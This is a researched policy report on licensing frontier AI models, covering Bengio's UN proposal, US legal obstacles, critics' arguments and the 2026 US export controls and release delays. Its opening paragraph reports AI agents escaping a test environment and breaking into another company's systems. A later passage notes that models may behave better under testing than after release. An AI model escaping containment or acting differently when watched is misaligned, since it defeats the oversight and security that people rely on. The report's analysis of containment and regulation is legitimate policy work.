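A release licence gives officials the most to examine, but it comes too late for some accidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because this happened during testing, a licence covering only public release would not have applied. Smith had warned in 2024 that regulating deployment alone could miss risks that arise during training, and the incident makes that warning more persuasive. A training licence could have required stronger isolation, but it would have helped only if the reviewers had known what to require.

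One compromise is to issue a licence only at release but make it depend on how the developer trained the model. Tarn would then know in January that it could be refused permission in September if its security was poor. That gives it a reason to be careful, but refusing a licence wouldn't recover stolen weights. Smith favours requirements at all three stages, though not necessarily three licences. A single licence would also cover all three if it were granted before development began and kept only while the developer met its conditions. This would require fewer applications, but the authority would have to keep checking on the developer after granting the licence.

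### Bengio's proposal and the scientists' letter

On 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, asked the UN Security Council to support licensing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* that France had convened the meeting, the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio named "medicine, aviation, and nuclear energy" as examples to follow, though Stanciuc's headline compares the proposal only to nuclear power.

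Regulators in these fields license different things. The FDA reviews a drug after several stages of research and before sale. The aviation authority approves an aircraft's design and separately approves its manufacture. A nuclear developer needs permission to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. Bengio's proposal most resembles the nuclear arrangement, because he wants developers to prove to outside experts that they can safely train a system and that they can safely release it. He also wants compulsory liability insurance, so his proposal combines a licence with a financial penalty for harm.

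Bengio left open who would issue the licences. A national agency could refuse permission to a company in its own country but not to a rival abroad, while an international agency would need governments to give it that power. He called for international agreements and said no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, but his speech did not include a draft treaty based on that principle.

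Three weeks later, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined hundreds of other scientists in a public appeal. News coverage made it sound close to a call for licensing. Reuters ran the headline *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), and BetaKit ran *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

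The 420 people who signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) did not ask for licences. They made three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt strong containment, and initially keep these models disconnected from the internet by default.
- An international body should standardise best practices for alignment and for forms of containment that allow more outside access. It should also record containment failures.
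- Organisations must report security incidents involving such failures to this body, and the reports should eventually become public.

The incident reports would be compulsory, but none of the recommendations would give the body power to approve or block a model. A signatory could think licensing is essential or a mistake, so it would be wrong to count the 420 as independent experts who support it. A company that opposes licences isn't necessarily disagreeing with them, though one that opposes compulsory incident reports is.

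The wording of the letter also made it easier for people with different views to sign. The scientists accepted that the recent incidents could be seen either as evidence of how much alignment matters or as preventable lapses in ordinary cybersecurity, and they asked for work on both. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign. Reuters reported that he mainly blames engineering failures for the incidents. That view is compatible with much of what the letter recommends on containment, so little can be inferred from his decision about what he thinks of the individual measures. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, made a proposal closer to licensing. BetaKit described his idea for an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing, evaluation and release.

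### How a US licensing law could survive in court

Supporters of licensing have studied in detail the legal challenges an American licensing law would face. Mark and Scher call licensing a sound policy but conclude that no federal agency has the power to introduce it. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a general phrase in the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push power plants from coal towards other sources. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies' readings.

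A president could not safely fill the gap with an executive order. Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher think the act might support requiring reports about large training runs but is a poor basis for stopping a release. Congress would therefore have to pass a new statute. The statute should explicitly authorise the agency to restrict the publication of weights and customers' access to hosted models. If lawmakers want a training licence, it should cover training too.

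The First Amendment's protection of free speech raises a different problem. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of a language model counts as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people use models to produce. They think model weights are less likely to be protected, because weights instruct a machine and nobody uses them to exchange ideas. Still, they advise legislators to assume strong protection. Under that assumption, a licence would be a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it happens.

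Courts accept some licensing schemes of this kind, provided that the law sets clear standards, the agency decides promptly, the applicant can go to court, and the government carries the burden of justifying a refusal. The last requirement conflicts with the central idea of licensing, that the developer should prove safety. A statute could split the burden by requiring Tarn to file a complete safety case and requiring the agency, if it refused, to show a court which published standard the model had failed. An incomplete safety case would not count as an application, so Kelsey could still reject a thin file, but she would find it harder to reject a complete one on general suspicion.

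Courts don't require these safeguards if a rule is content-neutral, meaning it doesn't single out particular topics or views. A requirement to keep a model isolated during testing might qualify. A test of whether the model gives instructions for a biological weapon probably would not, because officials would be judging what the text is about. The government would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They think biological weapons fit this precedent better than loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract. A statute would therefore be safer if it named specific dangers and tied each test to one of them. Rules aimed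 at loss of control, the risk that worries many supporters most, could still be the hardest to defend in court.

Mark and Scher see speed as the largest obstacle. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the office can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer the comments, whereas Tarn trained its whole model in about six months. If the agency also wants to send developers a standard questionnaire, the Paperwork Reduction Act adds its own notices and reviews. The steps that Mark and Scher list come to 268 days, but their stated total is 208 because it leaves out the final 60-day review.

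Congress could exempt the agency from these procedures, or set deadlines too short for the usual review. Agencies can also skip public comment for "good cause", but courts read that exception narrowly. A judge blocked the federal mask mandate on transport during the COVID-19 pandemic partly because the health agency had misused it. An exemption in the statute would be safer, but the agency would still have to give reasons, because courts strike down decisions that are arbitrary or contradict the evidence. In 2024, Smith described the science of AI evaluation as in its infancy. The weaker the tests are, the more easily Tarn's lawyers could argue that a refusal was arbitrary.

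A state could pass a licensing law without federal rulemaking, as California, New York and Illinois have done with laws that impose lighter duties. The law would still have to comply with the First Amendment, which also applies to states.

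## The case against licensing frontier models

A licensing law could survive every court challenge and still fail in practice. Some critics expect the most dangerous developers to ignore it, and some expect the largest companies to profit from it. Others doubt that officials can judge a model well enough to decide whether to license it, or that an approval process designed for drugs suits software that keeps changing. A better-designed licence could address some of these objections, but probably not all.

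### Enforcing a licence as training gets cheaper

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that licensing would be hard to enforce in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a 2023 essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. A malicious developer won't apply for a licence, so the government has to find unlicensed training itself. It could make data centres report customers who use unusually large amounts of computing power. But as chips improve and engineers find more efficient methods, the same capability takes less computing power, so officials have to monitor smaller customers in more countries.

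Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold. Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost of training Falcon, one of the most capable open language models when they wrote, below $1 million. Training took 384 chips and 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the rental prices they quote, so their estimate assumes either a price near the bottom of that range or a bulk discount. Many organisations could afford even the higher figure.

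They also considered a licence limited to the most powerful models, which they thought might be more feasible but would "at most, buy a few years of time". Tarn's training run gives an idea of how many. Its 50,000 chips run for 100 days, or 120 million chip-hours, which would cost $240 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A 44-fold fall over seven years means the cost halves about every 15 months. At that rate, a rival could match Tarn's model for $24 million after a little over four years, and for $2.4 million after eight and a half. Language models may not follow the same path as image recognition. But if costs keep falling at all, a licence that covers only expensive training runs will eventually no longer cover models with today's capabilities.

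Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell of Harvard offer a partial reply in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They point out that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies renting it out may notice. The cost of training the most advanced models has also been rising, which could leave only a few developers to watch. This doesn't contradict Kapoor and Narayanan, because matching last year's best model can get cheaper while beating it gets more expensive.

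Whether a licence is enforceable enough therefore depends on its purpose. A licence can make the first developers to reach a dangerous capability, who will probably have the largest data centres, test for it before it spreads, but it can only delay the spread. The delay is useful if other people use the time, for instance to repair software that a model with that capability could attack. It is much less useful if a foreign government trains an equivalent model outside the scheme.

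### Protecting the companies that already lead

Kapoor and Narayanan also objected that licensing would leave state-of-the-art AI to a handful of companies. If thousands of applications run on one model, a flaw in that model exposes them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same tool, an applicant rejected by one employer may be rejected by all of them. The companies would also decide what chatbots may talk about, and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted a diverse group of academics, companies and nonprofits to build and test advanced models instead, though they accepted that open models need guardrails too.

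*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) draws some evidence from other licensed industries. It is the full academic version of the Stanford HAI brief, so the two count as one source against licensing. It cites a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, but that figure includes research that a company would have done anyway, so it doesn't show what approval itself costs. The article's evidence on professional licences is more direct but mixed. Lobbying by doctors' groups is associated with a higher chance that a state licenses health occupations. Yet some studies found that licensing improved the quality of care, so a licence can protect patients as well as established doctors.

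Suppose that the testing, security and paperwork for a licence cost $20 million per model. Tarn spends $240 million on training, so its costs would rise by about 8 percent. For a rival that matches Tarn's model four years later for $24 million, costs would rise by 83 percent. The main effect of licensing on competition may therefore be to keep companies out of the market just behind the frontier, since the cost of chips already keeps them out of the frontier itself.

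Legislators could exempt the cheaper models, but by then these would have the capabilities that made Tarn's model seem to need a licence. If the authority has learned in the meantime that those capabilities are harmless, an exemption does no harm. If they are dangerous, legislators must either burden small developers or leave dangerous models unlicensed. Carpenter and Ezell add that approval may work best in an industry with few firms, because a regulator can keep track of them. The concentration that critics want to avoid would therefore make a licence easier to enforce.

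### Toothless and stifling at once

Supporters of licensing can reply that these two objections contradict each other, because a licence can't shield the leading companies from competition if anyone can train a powerful model in secret.

The reply works only if the developers who would evade the licence are the same ones who would compete with the leaders. In a hypothetical case, 20 organisations could train a model with dangerous hacking abilities: five large companies, 12 small companies and university labs, and three groups that ignore the law. The large companies pay for a licence, the 12 drop out because they can't afford one, and the three carry on without one. The rule has removed most of the competition without stopping the developers most likely to cause harm.

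In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler describes how broadcasting licences enriched the companies that held them, and how those companies used their political power to weaken the public duties attached. Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, from 2013 to 2017. Pirate stations broadcast without permission, and one that the commission shut down consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Pirates had too little reach to threaten the big broadcasters, so the licences could protect the companies that held them without stopping every unlicensed station.

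A pirate station's small reach also limits the harm it can do, but the same may not be true of a small AI developer. If only huge data centres can produce a dangerous model, unlicensed developers with a few hundred chips matter little, and the licence works where it is needed. If a small model can do great damage, Wheeler's comparison is too reassuring. The answer can also change over time, because a licence that holds back small companies in its first year may miss most dangerous models by its eighth.

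So Kapoor and Narayanan can make both objections without contradiction, because they expect malicious developers to evade the law and legitimate small ones to lose out. Wheeler's two objections are harder to reconcile. He quotes a leaked Google email that said training and experimenting now took only "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". If that were true of models good enough to replace Google's, a licence could protect Google only among customers who insist on a licensed supplier.

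Wheeler still wanted a strong regulator. He proposed a new federal agency that would set standards for the effects of all AI products, licensed or not. His example is a talking Elmo toy, which had to meet the commission's limits on radio signals, although nobody told the manufacturer how to design it. Under his proposal, companies that quote him against licensing would still answer to the new agency. Google, Meta and Microsoft give unrestricted donations to Brookings, but Wheeler was arguing against a proposal that Microsoft supported.

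### What officials can measure and check

An enforceable licence would still need officials who can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. For any proposed rule, Guha and colleagues ask whether compliance would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost, and whether anyone could comply at all. The second question depends on whether engineers know how to do what the rule requires and whether an agency has the staff and powers to check.

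Guha and colleagues use bioweapons as their main example of a rule that may not match its target. In 2023, students without scientific training at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemics. The chatbots suggested four possible viruses and explained how someone might obtain them. Guha and colleagues found similar information on Wikipedia, and argued that inspecting laboratories and suppliers of genetic material might prevent more attacks than restricting language models.

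Their comparison covers the chatbots of 2023 and general pointers, so it can't show that later models add little to what a library offers. Models now add a good deal in hacking, at least. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the abilities that Anthropic announced for its Mythos model in April 2026 a breakthrough. But the test is still sound, and a regulator should ask how much more harm a person could do with the model than without it, and whether controlling something else would work better.

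Guha and colleagues then apply their two questions to four kinds of rule. Public disclosure seems to take little government effort because the company does most of the work. It helps only if readers can understand the information, act on it and check it. The US government struggled to describe its own AI. A 2020 executive order required agencies to publish lists of the systems they used, but at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so, and the border agency initially left out its face recognition system. A company faces a harder task if a law requires it to predict every effect of a general-purpose model.

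Registration gives information to officials rather than the public, and somebody has to verify it. In a sample of registered clinical trials, almost 55 percent broke federal reporting rules, even though fines could reach thousands of dollars a day, and officials were reluctant to punish anyone. An AI model's registration can also become outdated, because the developer can make the model more capable after filing the form, for instance by connecting it to new software. A broad duty to register could overwhelm the agency, since Hugging Face alone hosted more than 120,000 models. And if the duty discouraged outside researchers from studying models, officials could know less than before.

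Licensing has all these problems and some of its own, because an official has to decide whether the model is good enough. A car safety agency can recreate common crashes in tests, but a general-purpose model has no single use to recreate. Developers also update models often, so the licensing authority would need a rule for when a change requires a new licence. It would also need experts to apply that rule, yet fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government in 2022.

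The FDA's experience shows that officials can license AI, but also that licensing frontier models would be hard. By August 2024, the agency had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, and it was working on plans that would let companies make agreed updates without applying again. But most of these devices do one narrow job. The agency had cut its median review time for standard drug applications to 10.1 months by 2018, and researchers suspect that it did so partly by accepting weaker evidence. Even a review of that length would take more than three times as long as the three months between the end of Tarn's training and its planned release.

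Supporters can reasonably reply that an evaluator doesn't need to know who will buy Tarn's model to test whether it can break into a hardened network. A licence that covers only a few named dangers, as Mark and Scher recommend for constitutional reasons, would therefore avoid much of the objection about uses. It would also need fewer experts than a licence for every risk that AI poses.

Audits lack agreed standards, according to Guha and colleagues. New York City twice delayed enforcing a law on bias audits of hiring software because companies and others kept asking what the audit had to cover. Companies can also control what an auditor sees. The hiring software company HireVue advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit, but it appears to have narrowed the audit's scope, and it made readers sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing the results. Guha and colleagues still favour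 third-party audits if a public body supervises the auditors, because such audits require less of the government's own staff.

They also recommend reporting harmful incidents, with some reports compulsory, so that regulators learn which dangers are real before writing detailed rules. Wheeler wants a single new AI agency, but they reject that idea because at least eight federal agencies already regulate AI in their own fields. Critics of licensing therefore disagree about what should replace it.

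Guha and colleagues add that a compulsory government review before release can work as a licence, whatever the law calls it. The Center for American Progress argues that this happened in 2026, when the US government's "voluntary" testing scheme became a de facto licensing regime.

### Why drug approval is a poor fit, and what could carry over

Carpenter and Ezell take a position between the critics and the supporters. They doubt that the conditions yet exist for approving models the way the FDA approves drugs, but they think regulators and researchers could create those conditions.

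They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto based on the results. The two strengthen each other. A drug company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator demands stronger evidence than the company would. It also has reason to behave well, because most of its future profit depends on drugs the regulator hasn't approved yet. A frontier developer that keeps releasing new models might have a similar incentive.

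The system relies on the regulator knowing what the product is. A drug is a particular molecule, so doctors can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. Tarn's model could change within weeks of its release. One customer might train it further on chemistry papers, and another might connect it to software that lets it act on its own. Each version could carry different risks, and a test of the original might reveal little about them. Customers could apply for their own approvals, but they usually know less about the model than Tarn does and may lack the access needed to test it. Carpenter and Ezell mention research into models that resist harmful modification. That research would help if it succeeded. If the model runs only on Tarn's servers, Tarn could also limit how customers change it.

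A thief could copy an unapproved model and use it, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused. This strengthens the case for requiring a licence to train models.

Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and deep uncertainty about harm the two greatest obstacles to licensing frontier models. Drug regulators know that many medicines damage the liver, and they can measure how often. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. The economist Frank Knight described a harder situation, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. With frontier AI, regulators may not even be able to list all the possible harms.

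The same calculation is much less reassuring for Tarn's model. A million test conversations without a disaster would put the risk below about 3 in a million per conversation. If the public holds 100 million conversations a day, there could still be up to 300 disasters a day. Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble real use. Users may try things that no tester thought of, and a model may behave better during a test than after release. Banking regulators ran stress tests before 2008 but didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

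Supporters of licensing can answer that testers should measure the worst a model can do rather than how often it goes wrong, since one success is enough to show that a model can design a dangerous virus. But failing to find an ability doesn't show that the model lacks it, and testers look mainly for dangers they have already imagined.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a regulator should do when no test can show whether a model is safe. Supporters of licensing put the burden of proof on the developer, so they would refuse permission. Carpenter and Ezell warn against automatically using the worst imaginable outcome to justify the strictest rule. A regulator who did so might never approve anything.

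A bad drug usually injures only the people who take it, but a copied AI model can injure people even in countries that refused to approve it. One country's licence therefore gives its citizens only partial protection, and developers may move to places with weaker rules. For these reasons, Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs. They are somewhat encouraged by the history of drug regulation, in which Europe moved towards the stricter American system instead of pulling American standards down.

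Even a powerful regulator may not get all the evidence it demands. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. The conditions that supporters want to attach to a release licence, such as continued testing, could also go unmet unless the authority is willing to withdraw licences.

Carpenter and Ezell would keep making permission depend on testing as a possible goal, and approach it in stages. The United States regulated drugs this way. A 1906 law let the government remove dangerous drugs from sale but not block them beforehand. The government gained that power in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress required proof that a drug works. Over those decades, scientists developed better trials and ways to measure side effects. For AI, the early stages could be reporting duties, records of incidents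 and standard tests, from which regulators would learn what to look for before they had to approve or refuse a model.

Drug regulation developed this way over most of a century. Carpenter and Ezell accept that a severe AI accident during such a gradual build-up might be hard to recover from, and that this could justify strict rules from the start.

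## The US testing order of June 2026 and the licensing dispute

In the summer of 2026, the US government kept two leading AI models from the public for two to three weeks each. Congress had passed no licensing law, and the president had just signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Critics on the left and the right called the result licensing in practice. It is the closest the United States has come to a trial of licensing, but officials improvised it without most of the features that supporters of licensing want.

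### From drug approval to a voluntary framework

The administration started from an idea much like Javorsky's. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would let companies release risky models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) linked the plan to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials in April.

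The order that officials drafted was much weaker. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, two legal scholars, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), describe a leaked text that let companies choose whether to give the government early access and disclaimed any licensing requirement. President Trump still called off the signing on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had phoned him that morning, reportedly to pass on a worry that voluntary review could turn into de facto licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein worried instead that if a dangerous model arrived before the government had a settled process, the White House would improvise under pressure and probably overreach.

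Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identified two notable changes: the government would get up to 30 days of early access instead of 90, and the officials to be consulted now included the Commerce Secretary.

The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under section 3(a), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Under section 3(b), developers may give the government access to such a model before they share it with other trusted partners. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

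That disclaimer means that section 3 creates no licensing power, but it doesn't stop an agency from using a power that Congress gave it in another law, and section 5(a) expressly preserves such powers. Under section 5(c), the order also gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court.

### Eighteen days of export controls on Fable

Ten days after the signing, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a power of this kind when it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to export Fable 5, which it had just released to the public, or the related Mythos 5. The requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, though no rule had barred them from using Fable.

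The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

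Neither provision fits easily. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, while the directive applied to foreigners from every country. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable users get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or source code. Commerce could reply that access still lets some of the technology out, because a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay fairly calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain", since Commerce's earlier advice contradicts the theory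 behind it.

The two sides disputed the facts as well as the law. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns. Both sides had reason to present themselves well, and Commerce didn't publish the evidence that could have settled the dispute.

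Four members of the House, two from each party, asked for that evidence on 18 June. In a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked which tests supported the decision, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide. In July, the head of the responsible Commerce bureau told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

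The restriction had ended by then. On 26 June, Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5. On 30 June, it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 without a published legal order. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to offer the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the government's first such request before a release. OpenAI complied on 26 June, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

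Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public got access on 9 July. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this as a green light, a White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted". That may be legally accurate, but OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its main product overnight, so it had good reason not to treat a government request as optional.

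In early August, officials finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for and declined to publish it. Axios's *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It excludes open models, even though the case for review before release is strongest for published weights.

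### Why critics of different politics called it licensing

The liberal Center for American Progress objects mainly to the president's unchecked power. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it argues that Trump took control of model releases without clear authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. The administration could therefore show favouritism, for example by secretly naming one political party, but not the other, a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election. The think tank also fears retaliation, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Yet it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider giving presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

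The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes government approval of AI in any form, but thinks this informal version was in some ways worse than a formal one. Nobody outside the government knew what had made Fable too dangerous to release, or what later made it safe enough. The FDA must at least decide on technical grounds, and a company can challenge its decision, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Cato therefore asks Congress to set the rules for the process by statute and limit it to significant risks.

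Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, reached a similar conclusion in late June in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball had argued when Trump signed the order that it really set up involuntary licensing, and he now thought he had been proven right. The administration didn't seem to know what a company would have to do to win approval, and Ball expected it to refuse every request for a general release until it had a standard.

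That last forecast proved wrong within days. Fable returned on 1 July and GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, before the August framework existed. The government was willing to approve models without a published standard, which makes its decisions less restrictive than Ball feared but no easier to predict. Ball's larger claim is also slightly overstated. The licence requirement for Fable rested on a 2018 statute, so Commerce could have imposed it even if Trump had never signed the June order. Sacks's warning is overstated too, because although a kind of de facto licensing did follow, nobody has shown that the voluntary programme caused it.

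Delay matters to developers because, as Ball points out, they earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Suppose Tarn, which spent $240 million on training, expects to earn $100 million a month during that period. An 18-day suspension would cost it $60 million in sales, a quarter of the training cost, unless its customers bought later.

### Ball's alternative

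Ball would have outside experts audit each leading developer instead of having officials approve each model. The auditors would check whether the company follows its own safety framework and how it governs the use of AI to build more powerful AI. They would work for government-licensed private bodies, which can pay more and get computing power faster than government agencies can. The law could require the largest developers to hold an auditor's certificate or reward them for holding one, for instance with some protection from liability.

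Ball's reasons for regulating the company include the familiar points that models keep changing and that they can do harm before release. He adds that future models may differ for each user. He accepts that auditors would at first hold companies to rules the companies wrote themselves, but argues that nobody else yet knows how to write better ones and that the auditors would learn as they worked.

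A compulsory certificate would come close to a licence for the company, with private auditors doing most of the checking. The essay is therefore a stronger argument against approving models one at a time than against requiring permission at all.

Ball wasn't strictly independent when he wrote it. He disclosed that OpenAI would be his next employer and that he was affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes auditing bodies of this kind. But a year earlier, he and Ketan Ramakrishnan had argued for regulating large developers rather than particular models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). So the new job probably doesn't explain his position, though it is a reason to look for others who hold the same view.

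### A foundation for mandatory review

Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the June order is a good start but should be made compulsory, because a voluntary programme can't bind a reckless developer or one that stops cooperating. It argues that hacking is the best place to begin because it is easier to test than most dangers, since a model either exploits a software flaw or doesn't. Officials could therefore set a threshold for hacking ability and review every model that crosses it.

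This answers part of the case against licensing made by Guha and colleagues, who doubted that officials could measure what they were supposed to regulate. But in the dispute over Fable, Anthropic and Commerce disagreed over how easily users could get past the model's safeguards, and whether doing so gave them anything that other models didn't. A test of raw hacking ability can show which models deserve a review, but not how strong the safeguards must be before the public gets access.

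### Can the state test models, and will it abuse the power?

The evidence on testing is mixed. Anthropic says it and the US government spent weeks attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. Commerce restricted the model anyway after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, according to an Anthropic statement summarised in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Either the earlier tests missed something important or officials overreacted to something minor. Ball reported that senior officials had fired a new head of CAISI within days and that its staff had been under a stop-work order for much of the time since Mythos appeared.

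CAISI nevertheless tested GPT-5.6 in time for a release in early July. Sam Altman said OpenAI made many changes during its talks with officials, according to Fortune (2026). This suggests that government review can affect a product, although Altman had a reason to speak well of the review because he would need the same officials' goodwill for the next release. His account also shows how much the reviewers relied on OpenAI's engineers. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the review made GPT-5.6 safer or only delayed its release.

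Whether the government abused its power is just as hard to judge. If it had restricted Fable only to punish Anthropic, it would have had little reason to hold back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability, so a real security concern could explain both decisions. But Anthropic received a sudden legal directive after its launch, while OpenAI received a request before its own. That difference may reflect hostility to Anthropic, or officials may simply have learned to act earlier. Because of the secrecy, no one can prove that the government retaliated, and the government can't show that it didn't.

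### Licensing as such, or licensing without a law

Most of the complaints are about the lack of a statute. Under a law with published criteria, Commerce would have had to name the standard that Fable failed and give Anthropic its evidence. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, as Anthropic said, officials would have had to explain why they restricted only Fable. A judge could have examined any classified evidence in private. The episode is therefore strong evidence against letting officials block models without these safeguards, but much weaker evidence against the kind of licence that Mark and Scher describe.

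Anthropic supports this distinction. In its June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company has an obvious interest in getting its product back, but two think tanks that agree on little else also objected to the lack of rules.

Some problems would remain even if Congress passed a licensing law. Congress can order an agency to publish a standard, but it can't ensure that the agency knows what a good one contains, and CAISI would still need more experts. Delay would still be expensive. Cato adds that even the FDA can give in to political pressure. These are objections to licensing itself, and the summer's events give them some support, especially on staffing. Those events also weaken the assumption that there would be no licensing without a licensing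 law. When officials became alarmed about a model, they used an export rule written for other purposes, much as Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned 17 days before.

Congress hasn't yet defined the government's power to hold back a model. In September, Senate negotiators worked on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Safety and consumer groups urged senators to have the government set binding standards and to let states go further, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The White House instead signed a voluntary accord with six companies, which have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors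 by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). That is a step towards Ball's proposal, but it leaves the government's power as undefined as it was in June.

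## Strict liability and its critics

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, thinks the main instrument against AI catastrophe should be liability rather than licensing or other advance regulation, with regulation filling the gaps. He was replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which argues that liability should play only a supporting role. Both sides fear the same disasters, but they disagree about whether the threat of a lawsuit can stop a company from risking more damage than it could ever pay for.

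### Why Weil would put liability first

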